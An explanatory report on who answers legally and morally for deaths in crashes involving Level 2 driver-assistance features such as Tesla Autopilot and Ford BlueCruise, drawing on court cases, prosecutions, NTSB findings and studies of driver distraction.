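# Accountability for Deaths Involving Driver-Assistance Features: Drivers, Firms and Engineers

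## What are these features, and what is accountability?

Driver-assistance features do part of the driving, such as holding a speed or keeping to a lane, while the person at the wheel remains the driver. Carmakers have installed them on millions of vehicles. People have died in crashes with these features switched on, and each death raises the question of who should answer for it: the driver who was supposed to watch the road, the company that sold the feature, or the engineers and executives who designed it and chose to release it. In the United States, several bodies decide this, each under its own rules. Juries award damages, prosecutors bring charges, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, can order a recall.

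### How the features work

Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver sets, slows the car behind slower traffic and speeds it up again when the lane clears. Lane centring steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane, using a camera to detect the painted lines. Together they can control a car's speed and steering for miles along a highway while the driver does little except watch.

Automatic emergency braking acts only when its sensors detect a likely collision. It brakes if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver has braked too gently. It normally comes with a forward collision warning, usually a chime and a light on the instrument panel.

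Both kinds of system have trouble with stationary objects at high speed. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and can only recommend changes, described the problem (NTSB, 2026) after two fatal crashes in 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, which combines adaptive cruise control and lane centring. Above 65 mph, the cruise control on these Fords does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because the sensors can mistake signs and overpasses for stopped cars at long range, and braking hard for an overpass endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual did not mention the cut-off. Ford's emergency braking has no such speed limit for vehicles ahead, but it needs high confidence from radar and camera together. Ford's representatives told investigators that they would not expect current systems of this type to reach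 that confidence for a stationary car at high speed in the dark. The car may therefore well not brake for a stopped vehicle in a fast lane, where an inattentive driver most needs it to.

These features therefore depend heavily on driver monitoring, which checks whether the human is paying attention. Makers measure attention indirectly, using either a sensor in the steering system that detects the slight turning force of a hand on the wheel or a camera that tracks the driver's eyes and head. Ford's camera system issues an alert after the driver looks away for five continuous seconds, then issues louder ones and finally slows the car. A 0.2-second glance at the road resets the timer. In the last five seconds before one of the crashes, in San Antonio, the driver was looking mostly at the navigation screen, and the system classed him as attentive. The NTSB noted that no federal minimum standard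 covered any of these features when Ford built the cars.

### The levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5, and US regulators use its scale.

| Level | What the feature does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or helps for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives and supervises constantly |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Drives and supervises constantly |
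| 3 | Drives under limited conditions | Takes over when the feature requests it |
| 4 | Drives under limited conditions | Need not take over |
| 5 | Drives everywhere, in all conditions | Need not take over |

The important line is between Levels 2 and 3. The version of the chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public-education campaign, uses the words "You are driving" up to Level 2, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, and "You are not driving" from Level 3 upwards, even in the driver's seat. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* similarly describes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor", while at Level 3 the system drives and the person must be available to take over on request.

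In practice, Level 2 and Level 3 features differ in who must notice trouble. A driver using a Level 2 feature must spot a stopped truck and act without any prompting. The feature may sound an alert, but the driver cannot assume that no alert means no danger, because the maker has not promised that the system will detect every hazard or even its own failure. A Level 3 feature must detect that it is reaching its limits and request that the driver take over, and until it does, the driver may attend to something else. Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 therefore shifts the duty to notice trouble from the driver to the machine, and arguably to its maker.

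The scale grades how the driver and the system divide the work of driving, not how well the system drives. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) responds to traffic lights and steers through city streets, which is far more than the Ford system can do, but it is also Level 2 because Tesla requires the driver to supervise it throughout. Ford plans to launch a Level 3 "eyes-free" system in 2028, according to the news syndicator ArcaMax.

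Emergency braking is separate from these features. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) allows for crash-avoidance features in vehicles at any level. It excludes systems that only warn the driver, because they neither take over any of the driving nor change the driver's role. The systems are separate in the hardware too. On the Fords, BlueCruise worked even when the driver had switched emergency braking off. So when a car under Level 2 control hits something, two different systems may have failed, and a lawyer has to specify which one the complaint is about.

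### What carmakers call them, and what Tesla sells now

The name "BlueCruise" borrows from "cruise control", an old and modest term. Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" suggest much more automation, and NHTSA has contrasted Tesla's naming with that of other makers, which tend to prefer words like "assist". That comparison appears in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the leading American case. Whether the names mislead drivers is itself a legal dispute.

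Tesla's Autopilot combined adaptive cruise control (which Tesla calls traffic-aware cruise control) with lane centring (Autosteer). It came as standard on new Teslas from April 2019. In January 2026 Tesla announced that new cars would no longer include Autosteer, and by September 2026 the only Level 2 package it offered was Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Tesla first released the predecessor, Full Self-Driving Beta, to selected drivers in October 2020. It has sold the current version only by subscription since February 2026. Stinson (2026), in *Tesla's FSD Feature May Be Popular With Seniors*, put the number of subscribers at 1.74 million in December. In Europe Tesla markets the product as "Tesla Assisted Driving". *Benavides* concerns the older product, Autopilot.

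### The Key Largo crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, a few miles from his home. The road has two lanes, no divider and little lighting, and vehicles often stop beside it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out what happened next, mostly from facts that neither side contested.

McGee had Autopilot on. Because he was not on a highway, traffic-aware cruise control limited the car to 45 mph. He overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph while Autosteer kept steering. About 66 seconds before the impact, the dashboard displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it.

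Then he dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it. The road ahead met another at a T-intersection with a stop sign, and a Chevrolet Tahoe was parked in the car's path. The Tesla's sensors detected the stop sign, the painted stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. The car gave no audible warning and its emergency brakes did not engage, although both the collision warning and the emergency braking could operate at up to 90 mph. Tesla's manual gave the warning system a range of up to 525 feet, which a car at 62 mph covers in a little under six seconds. With 1.65 seconds left, Autopilot shut itself off, showing a visual alert but giving no reason. The car ran through the intersection and hit the side of the Tahoe, pushing it into two people on foot. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

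McGee told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and had not been looking. He told the police, "I've been using cruise control", but Autopilot was also steering the car, which ordinary cruise control does not do. Both sides could use his later testimony. He accepted that stopping at signs was his job, and that if he had been watching he would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed. But he also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

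In three months of owning the car, McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts", Tesla's term for when the car withdraws Autopilot because the driver is inattentive. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. He had received one strikeout and five audible warnings on this drive alone. Card Sound Road was also outside the feature's operational design domain, the roads and conditions for which a maker designs a feature. Tesla's manual described Autosteer as intended only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on Card Sound Road. Tesla's position was that at Level 2 the driver decides whether switching the feature on is appropriate.

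Before trial, the parties still disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled emergency braking and Autopilot's speed control. Alan Moore, an expert for the victims' side, acknowledged that he had never offered a conclusive opinion that emergency braking should have triggered.

### How many deaths, and what the numbers leave out

Published counts cover deaths in crashes where a driver-assistance feature was, or may have been, switched on, but none reliably counts the deaths these features caused. Tesla Deaths' *Every Tesla Accident Resulting in Death* listed 65 such deaths as of 27 November 2025, two of them with Full Self-Driving, out of 772 deaths in all crashes involving Teslas. It includes deaths "whether or not the Tesla or its driver were at fault". Another site, Tesla Death, listed 104 deaths with Autopilot and six with Full Self-Driving in October 2026. The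 two sites probably classify many of the same crashes differently. Eleven months of new crashes are unlikely to explain the gap, because the second site's total for all Tesla deaths, 795, is only 23 higher.

The official data come from NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, first issued in 2021. It requires a carmaker to report a crash if a Level 2 feature was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. NHTSA cautions against treating the reports as a representative sample. Not all cars send crash data to the maker automatically, so makers never hear of some crashes. Ford filed 35 reports between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them about fatal crashes. The NTSB found that Ford learned of the San Antonio death two weeks late, from the driver's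 post on an owners' forum.

Tesla has filed roughly 85 per cent of all Level 2 reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, a running investigation by Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site that is sharply critical of the company. That share is weak evidence that Tesla's features are worse than others. Electrek itself believes that Tesla drivers cover more miles with assistance on than any other maker's customers, and makers do not have to report mileage. Across all US roads, 16,750 people died in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 for every 100 million miles, according to NHTSA figures reported in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026). The counts of 65 and 104 deaths cannot be converted into a comparable rate without data on how many miles people drove with a feature on,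 and on what sort of road.

The reports contain even less information about cause. The 30-second rule includes crashes where the driver had already taken back control, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) asked NHTSA to record the level of automation in use immediately before impact so that researchers could identify those cases. A maker may also claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports (2026), the product-testing organisation, argued that such accounts should rarely if ever be confidential. Tesla withholds the written account in 99.9 per cent of its reports, according to Electrek.

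One of the deaths that the site matched to a federal report shows how little evidence can remain. In Lake Mary, Florida, a truck hit the back of a Tesla that had stopped in a lane of moving traffic on an interstate, killing the 43-year-old man inside. State troopers could not explain why the car had stopped. Tesla's report listed the car's speed as zero and driver assistance as on. The feature could have stopped the car for no good reason or because the driver had stopped responding, and these facts are consistent with either explanation.

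### Forms of accountability

Accountability takes several forms, and a person or firm can face one without the others. The most common in these cases is paying damages. The injured person, or the family of someone who died, sues and must show that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and must prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction can lead to prison.

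NHTSA looks at a whole fleet of vehicles, and if it finds a safety defect, it can have them repaired or taken off the road. It does not compensate anyone. The NTSB determines the probable cause of a crash and makes recommendations, but it cannot compel anyone to follow them. It found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's distraction and overreliance on automation, and that the system's inability to detect the stationary car was a contributing factor. This finding does not determine who should pay for the crash.

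In professional discipline, a licensing body suspends or revokes a person's licence, as it might a doctor's. It applies only to people who hold a licence, and most American software engineers do not. Moral blame requires no institution and depends on what a person knew, what they could have done, and whether they had a fair chance to do better. A company can owe millions for a defective design even if no individual there behaved badly, and an executive may deserve blame for a decision that broke no law.

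Most claims for damages rest on negligence, strict product liability or both. Negligence is carelessness that causes harm. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have in the same position, and so caused their loss. A driver who takes his eyes off the road to look for a phone is a typical example. Companies can also be negligent, for instance in how they test a product or what they tell buyers about it. The court judges the defendant's conduct, so what the defendant knew at the time and what precautions were available both matter.

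Under strict product liability, a seller must pay for harm that a defective product causes, even if the seller took all reasonable care. This rule is usually justified on the grounds that a manufacturer can find and fix dangers that a buyer cannot detect, and can spread the cost of injuries across all buyers. The claimant still has to prove that a defect existed and caused the injury. A defect may lie in the manufacture of a single unit, in a design that every unit shares, or in inadequate warnings. Disputes over software tend to be about design and warnings, because every car with the same version runs the same code.

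Benavides's estate and Angulo used both routes against Tesla, alleging defective design, defective manufacture, failure to warn and negligent misrepresentation. Tesla asked the court to dismiss all four claims before trial. It argued, among other things, that there was no evidence it had proximately caused the injuries, meaning that its role was close and substantial enough for the law to attach liability. McGee's own account showed that he had been careless, but this did not automatically defeat the case against Tesla, because one injury can have more than one proximate cause.

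## When is the driver legally responsible?

McGee was held responsible for his carelessness even though he was using Autopilot, and Tesla was held responsible too. American police, prosecutors and courts treat a person using a Level 2 feature as the driver, with all of a driver's duties. No driver is known to have defeated a charge over a death by arguing that the car was driving. But prosecutors have brought few such cases, and the best known ended in a plea.

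### Why the person at the wheel is still the driver

State traffic codes define a driver broadly. California's, for example, covers anyone who "drives or is in actual physical control of a vehicle". A person who can brake, steer or switch off the driver-assistance feature at any moment has that control, even when he is not exercising it. Offences such as speeding and running a red light also generally require no proof of intent, so a driver gains little by showing that software chose the speed.

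In *State v. Baker* (1977), a Kansas man caught speeding said that his cruise control had stuck and that he could not switch it off. The Kansas Court of Appeals upheld his conviction because he had chosen to hand part of the driving to the device. It distinguished his case from a sudden brake failure because cruise control, unlike brakes, is optional. The reasoning fits Level 2 features well, because drivers also choose to switch them on.

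The SAE scale gives more detail about what the driver is supposed to do. It is an engineering standard and cannot make anyone liable by itself, but lawyers and investigators rely on it. In the Key Largo case, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida recorded that both sides accepted that the operator of a Level 2 car is "in control of the vehicle and responsible for what occurs". They also agreed that McGee had not done a Level 2 driver's job, and that doing it could have prevented the collision or made it less severe. Even the victims' lawyers, who were trying to prove that the car was defective, did not dispute that McGee was driving.

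In a civil claim, the driver owes other people reasonable care, which involves less steering and more watching when the feature is on. Using the feature on a road that the manual rules out, or carrying on after repeated alerts, may be careless in itself. But the driver is not liable for everything the car does. If the feature steered the car into oncoming traffic too suddenly for an attentive driver to correct it, he might have done nothing wrong, and the victims would have a much stronger claim against the maker.

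### What a prosecutor has to prove

A driver who was ordinarily careless can be liable for damages but usually can't be convicted of a felony. The prosecutor must prove that the defendant drove in a way the law forbids, that this caused the death, and that the defendant had the state of mind the offence requires. That requirement differs between states, and the driver's trust in the feature matters more in some than in others.

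In California, felony vehicular manslaughter requires gross negligence. The driver must have created a high risk of death or serious injury that a reasonable person would have recognised. A driver who sincerely trusted Autopilot can still be guilty if that trust was unreasonable. If the driver was negligent but not grossly so, the offence can only be a misdemeanour.

Manslaughter in Texas requires recklessness, meaning that the driver knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregarded it. A driver who honestly believed that the car would stop has a better argument here, but the prosecutor can point to the warnings the driver saw. McGee's Tesla displayed a message each time he engaged Autosteer, telling him to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. A driver who did not recognise the risk but should have may be guilty of a lesser offence, criminally negligent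 homicide, which normally carries at most two years in a state jail, compared with up to 20 years in prison for manslaughter. Prosecutors can also fall back on traffic offences such as reckless driving.

A defendant may also argue that the feature's failure, not his own conduct, caused the death. This argument is weak at Level 2 because his conduct need not be the only cause, and he was responsible for catching such failures.

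### The prosecutions so far

On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad, who drove for a limousine service, was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S when it left a freeway in Gardena, California, at 74 mph and ran a red light. It hit a Honda Civic and killed Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Los Angeles County prosecutors charged him in October 2021 with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash while using a partially automated system, according to Krisher and Dazio (2022). (The Uber test operator convicted over a 2018 death in Arizona was supervising a prototype for her employer.)

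Riad first pleaded not guilty. In 2023 he pleaded no contest to both counts, with gross negligence, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. He had faced more than seven years in prison, Fortune (2023) reported. The judge instead gave him two years of probation, and he could face four years in state prison if he broke its terms, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla driver sentenced to probation for deadly Autopilot crash*. He also had to serve 90 days of house arrest, 100 hours of community service and 31 days of work service. A Tesla engineer had testified that nobody applied the brakes, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*.

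Because of the plea, no jury decided whether Autopilot made Riad less culpable. The sentence is only weak evidence that the judge thought it did, since judges weigh many other things, including a defendant's record. Prosecutors did, however, obtain a felony conviction against a driver whose car was steering itself.

An arrest in Washington state was based more directly on the driver's trust in the system. On 19 April 2024, Carl Hunter, 56, was driving a Tesla Model S with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on, behind a motorcycle in stop-and-go traffic, according to the Washington State Patrol's *Case Summary*. The car struck and killed the motorcyclist, Jeffrey Nissen, 28. Hunter told a trooper he had looked at his phone. The trooper arrested him on suspicion of vehicular homicide, citing his admitted inattention and his "putting trust in the machine to drive for him", as quoted in ABC News'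 *Tesla in Seattle-area crash that killed motorcyclist was using self-driving system*.

NPR (2025) found from police records that Hunter had switched the feature on about two minutes before the crash. For more than a minute, the car did not detect his hands on the wheel. Its emergency braking engaged, but he overrode it by pressing the accelerator. Prosecutors had not charged him when Nissen's estate sued Tesla, so no court had yet tested the trooper's theory.

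The BlueCruise prosecution involves alcohol as well as automation. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, Dimple Patel, 23, was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E hands-free at 72 mph through a Philadelphia work zone with a 45 mph limit. The car hit a stationary Hyundai, which struck a Toyota in front of it, and two men died. Pennsylvania State Police announced charges that September. NBC Philadelphia reported that they included homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence, involuntary manslaughter, tampering with evidence, reckless driving and illegal texting. The case was still pending with no trial date at the end of March 2026, according to Newsday.

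Patel's lawyer has argued that Pennsylvania law requires a finding that her intoxication caused the deaths, according to the Associated Press (2024). Evidence in the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) helps each side. Moments earlier, another driver in the same lane had swerved around the stopped cars, though he then lost control and hit the barriers. So an alert driver could have avoided the cars, but perhaps not easily. The investigators attributed Patel's failure to respond to a combination of impairment, speeding and disengagement, and said her disengagement was probably due to her phone and overreliance on BlueCruise. A defence lawyer could argue from this that alcohol was not decisive. But the prosecutor does not need to show that alcohol was the only cause, and several other charges do not depend on it.

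### Civil claims against drivers and their insurers

A family suing a driver has an easier task than a prosecutor because the standard of proof is lower in a civil case. If the driver has admitted looking at his phone, the two sides may have little left to dispute except the amount of damages.

The driver's liability insurer normally handles the defence and pays any settlement or judgment up to the policy limit, which is often small compared with the loss. Texas, for example, requires only $30,000 of cover for each person hurt and $60,000 for each crash. Few drivers could pay a large judgment themselves, so even a family with a strong case against the driver has good reason to sue the carmaker. A criminal court can also order restitution, such as the $23,000 Riad had to pay, but this mostly covers a family's direct financial losses.

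Insurers often offer the full policy limit early in return for a release of all claims against the driver. The family can then sue the carmaker separately. McGee had settled with Angulo and Benavides's estate before the trial against Tesla, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Tesla was the only defendant at trial, but the jury still had to consider how much of the fault was McGee's.

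### The Katy crash

A crash in Katy, Texas, has led to a criminal charge, a lawsuit against both the driver and the manufacturer, and a public dispute over what the car was doing. At about 8:03 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 was heading east on Rose Hollow Lane, a residential street with a 30 mph limit that ends at a junction where drivers must turn right. The car went straight on, crossed part of a driveway and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside.

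The driver, Michael Butler, 44, told police he had been using Full Self-Driving, and told paramedics the car was on "Autopilot". He said he was making a DoorDash delivery, had changed the music on the touch screen and had eventually "passed out". Police wrote in an arrest affidavit that the car reached 73 mph and that nobody touched the brake in the final minute, according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). Police found no alcohol or common street drugs in his system, and he said he had not felt ill.

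Avila's daughter and son-in-law, Jennifer and Justin Barbour, sued Butler and Tesla within a week, seeking more than $1 million plus punitive damages (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). Their petition repeated Butler's statement that an automated system was engaged. They accused Tesla of gross negligence and of failing to warn that its self-driving systems were defective. Tesla disputed Butler's account. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said cars using the feature go slowly on residential streets, and a Tesla software executive said Butler had floored the accelerator.

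On 15 July investigators published data recovered from the car. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), Butler had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. His statement that the feature was on is therefore technically correct, but the feature did not set the speed. The Associated Press (2026) took the finding to suggest that the software was not to blame. The finding certainly undermines the simplest version of the family's case, that the software drove the car into the house by itself.

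McGee also overrode his car's speed control, but he never pressed the accelerator more than 20 per cent of the way down, so it was arguable which functions should still have protected him. A driver who presses the pedal to the floor gives the car a much clearer command. The Barbours could still argue that a car able to detect the end of a road should not allow full acceleration towards a house, but that claim is about a missing safeguard, and Butler's use of Full Self-Driving does little to support it.

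The pedal data do not settle the criminal case either. Prosecutors charged Butler with manslaughter on 1 July, and a court set bail at $150,000 on condition that he wear an ankle monitor and not drive. No plea or trial had been reported by early December. The log can show how far the pedal went down, but not why. If Butler lost consciousness without warning and his foot pushed the pedal as he slumped, prosecutors would struggle to prove that he consciously disregarded a risk. If he was awake and pressed the wrong pedal, that might be negligence rather than recklessness. His best defence may therefore not involve automation. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its final report was due 12 to 24 months after it opened the investigation, according to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*.

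### Who controls the crash data

Crash data can also correct the police's mistaken first impressions. After a fatal Tesla crash in Spring, Texas, in April 2021, local officers said they believed nobody had been in the driver's seat. Claims Journal's *Automated Steering ‘Not Available’ on Texas Road Where Tesla Crashed* (2021) reported that home security footage showed the owner getting into the driver's seat. The NTSB later examined the steering wheel and the car's event data recorder and found that both front seats were occupied at impact.

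Most modern cars have an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of basic information such as speed and braking. Under the federal Driver Privacy Act of 2015, this data belongs to the car's owner or lessee, and investigators generally need consent, a court order or another legal basis to retrieve it. But speed and braking data do not show whether Autopilot was on, what the cameras detected or which alerts the driver received. Those records are usually in other computers in the car or on the maker's servers, and outsiders may need the maker's help to find and read them. Washington police extracted data and video from Hunter's car with Tesla's help.

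No federal rule requires carmakers to record automation data in a standard form. After the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB concluded that this leaves critical information inconsistent and inaccessible to local police, safety investigators, regulators and even carmakers, and it recommended recording requirements. Until those exist, a driver accused of a crime may depend on the carmaker for data, even though the carmaker benefits if the driver is blamed.

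According to the local news site Covering Katy, Tesla published its reading of the Katy log four days after the crash, more than three weeks before the NTSB released its findings. The two accounts agree about the accelerator, which is good evidence that Tesla described the pedal data accurately. However, both rely on the car's own records, and Tesla is a party to the federal investigation. Butler had no comparable way to publish his own analysis in those first days.

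In the Key Largo case the data took much longer to emerge. Lawyers for Benavides's estate and Angulo accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash. Tesla repeatedly denied having the material until a forensic expert hired by the lawyers recovered it. The company said it had made an honest mistake. The victims needed years of litigation and a specialist to obtain evidence that the car had recorded in 2019. McGee's confession had already established what he had done, but to make a case against Tesla as well, the victims needed the car's records to show what it had detected and how it had responded.

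## Can drivers supervise the feature, and is it fair to blame them?

McGee admitted that he had looked away, and at Level 2 the law treats looking away as the driver's failure. Whether that is fair depends on how well an ordinary person can supervise the feature. The evidence suggests people supervise it badly, and many do worse once they are used to the car, but it does not yet show that they crash more often as a result.

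### Why supervising is difficult

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that engineers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then leave a person to watch the machine and step in when it fails. But people are particularly bad at watching for rare failures. In experiments Norman Mackworth published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half-hour.

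A driver steering by hand finds out quickly when his attention lapses, because the car starts to drift. Lane centring removes that signal, because the car holds its lane equally well whether he is watching the road or reading a message. After hundreds of uneventful miles, he comes to believe that looking away is safe.

Even drivers who watch the road can fail to act because they trust the car too much. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes, after which the car failed to avoid an obstacle in its path. The researchers had explained the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities, and reminders had kept people's eyes on the road. Twenty-one people still hit the obstacle while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

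Taking back control also takes time. The driver has to look up, work out what is happening, choose between braking and steering, and act. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) found that Tesla drivers with both hands off the wheel took an average of 2.6 seconds to put one back after Autopilot reminded them. At McGee's speed of 62 mph, a car covers roughly 240 feet in that time, and his Autopilot shut off only 1.65 seconds before the impact. People may react faster in an emergency than to a routine reminder, but touching the wheel is only the first step, so an alert at that point probably could not have helped McGee much. That does not excuse his conduct in the preceding seconds, when an attentive driver would have had a clear view of the junction.

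### What drivers do with the feature on

Cameras in ordinary cars show that drivers look away from the road more when the feature is on. In *A Model for Naturalistic Glance Behavior Around Tesla Autopilot Disengagements* (2021), Alberto Morando and colleagues studied 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off on the highway and found that the drivers looked at the road less before switching it off than afterwards. In *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate Their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022), Patrick Ebel and colleagues analysed 10,139 driving sequences and found that the average glance at the touchscreen was 20 per cent longer with a Level 2 feature on than in manual driving.

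Drivers may be partly sensible to take longer glances away from the road when lane centring is on. If the car is less likely to drift, a longer look at the screen carries less risk of leaving the lane, but it carries as much risk as before of missing a parked car that the feature will not brake for. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) models drivers as dividing their attention between the road and another task, and compares the model's predictions with a year of data from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles. The model somewhat exaggerated the effect of lane centring, predicting glances that were slightly too long with it on and slightly too short with it off. The Mercedes data came partly from test drives and employees' commutes, so those drivers may not be typical.

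A more recent simulator experiment, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), supports the same conclusion. When the automation was driving, participants looked at a tablet more often and shifted their gaze to the speedometer less often than when they drove manually. But nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so people may take risks there that they would not take on a road.

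Glance studies show drivers' behavior at one point in time, while *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) examined how their habits develop. The researchers lent 2017 Volvo S90s with Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 feature, to 29 people in the Boston area for four weeks each. Analysts coded video from about 8,600 miles of driving on highways and similar roads, noting when drivers handled phones, used the car's controls, ate, groomed themselves or did anything else that needed their eyes and hands. Volvo changed the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups.

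| Share of driving time spent on distracting activities | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were cautious at first and less distracted with Pilot Assist on than without it, but within a month they were more distracted with it on. Group C, recruited for their heavy highway driving, were doing something else for about a third of the time they had Pilot Assist on, right from the start. Their introduction to the car had stressed the feature's benefits, whereas groups A and B had heard more about its limits. That difference may have contributed to group C's distraction, but so may the new software or the longer commutes, and the study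 cannot separate their effects.

The figures are less reliable than they look. In the second fortnight, group A used Pilot Assist for only about an hour in total and group B for 0.6 hours, so the most striking figure in the table, 24.7 per cent, rests on some 36 minutes of driving by ten people. Group B was also the only group with a statistically significant rise in overall distraction over manual driving in that fortnight, though group A did take both hands off the wheel far more often. Drivers chose when to switch the feature on. If they did so on easy stretches, where anyone might be tempted to check a phone, some of the difference comes from the road. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the IIHS's public summary, says that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it, which oversimplifies the results for the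 first fortnight.

Larger samples suggest that experience has a similar effect. For NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, researchers lent each of 120 drivers one of ten cars for four weeks and recorded 216,585 miles, about a third of them with steering and speed control both active. *Investigating the Impact of Driving Automation Systems on Distracted Driving Behaviors* (Dunn et al., 2021) compared drivers who had borrowed cars with drivers who owned them. Owners were nearly twice as likely to be distracted with the features on as with them off. Borrowers, who had less experience, were less distracted with them on.

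### What attention reminders teach

Makers rely on reminders to keep drivers watching. Mueller and colleagues gave 2020 Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used a Level 2 feature, trained them for an hour and a half, and recorded them for a month. At the time, Autopilot judged attention only by the turning force on the steering wheel. Its first reminder was a small icon, a line of text and a flashing blue light, with no sound. A driver who ignored it for about 15 seconds normally heard a beep, then two beeps. If the driver still didn't respond, the car slowed down and turned off access to Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

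The drivers received 3,858 reminders over 12,161 miles on Autopilot. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of silent reminders rose by 26 per cent, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of escalated ones fell by 64 per cent, from 4.2 to 1.5. The drivers had learned how long they could disengage before the car escalated its reminders. In the periods around silent reminders, the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month, and the share spent looking away from both the road and the display rose by nine. After a reminder ended, drivers took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner than in the first week.

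IIHS president David Harkey concluded that drivers will do exactly what the system trains them to do, which here meant nudging the wheel every few seconds. The fall in escalations suggests that stricter reminders might work better. The existing reminders changed drivers' behaviour, but they taught drivers to satisfy a sensor, which is easier than supervising a car.

A reminder is also poor proof of inattention. In about half of the silent reminders with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it hard enough for the sensor to detect. The reminder could also briefly draw drivers' eyes away from the road. The share of time they spent looking at the road fell from 77 per cent to 56 per cent as they turned to the display.

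Lockouts are more informative. The study's drivers had 16, or one for every 760 miles on Autopilot, and one driver accounted for 12 of them. McGee had about one per commute of roughly 100 miles, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. The software may have counted lockouts differently in 2019, but his record is much closer to the worst driver's in the study than to a typical driver's. Most drivers in the study were never locked out, which makes it harder to argue that nobody could have done better than McGee.

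The Tesla study included no manual driving for comparison, and the researchers examined only the ten seconds before and after each reminder. The drivers were getting used to an unfamiliar car as well as a new feature. Both the Tesla and the Volvo studies appeared in journals in 2025 but used older cars, and Tesla now also uses a cabin camera to monitor drivers.

### Whether distraction leads to more crashes

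None of these studies followed enough people for long enough to measure crashes. A driver who looks away for five seconds is probably safer with lane centring on than without it. But he may look away more often or for longer when it is on, and whether that outweighs the help is an empirical question. Reagan and colleagues considered it unclear whether drivers are safer with or without partial automation.

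The best crash data come from older cars. IIHS (2024) reported on police records and insurance claims for Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMW and Mini models from 2013 to 2017. Rogues with Nissan's Level 2 feature hit the vehicle in front 62 per cent less often than Rogues with no crash-avoidance systems, but Rogues with only emergency braking and adaptive cruise control did so 54 per cent less often. The apparent extra benefit was as large on slow roads, where people have little reason to use the feature, as on fast ones. Jessica Cicchino, who led the analysis, suspected that better headlights explained some of it, since the cars with the Level 2 feature were more likely to have them and the difference was greatest after dark. In the BMWs, she found no significant effect on crashes in which a car left its lane.

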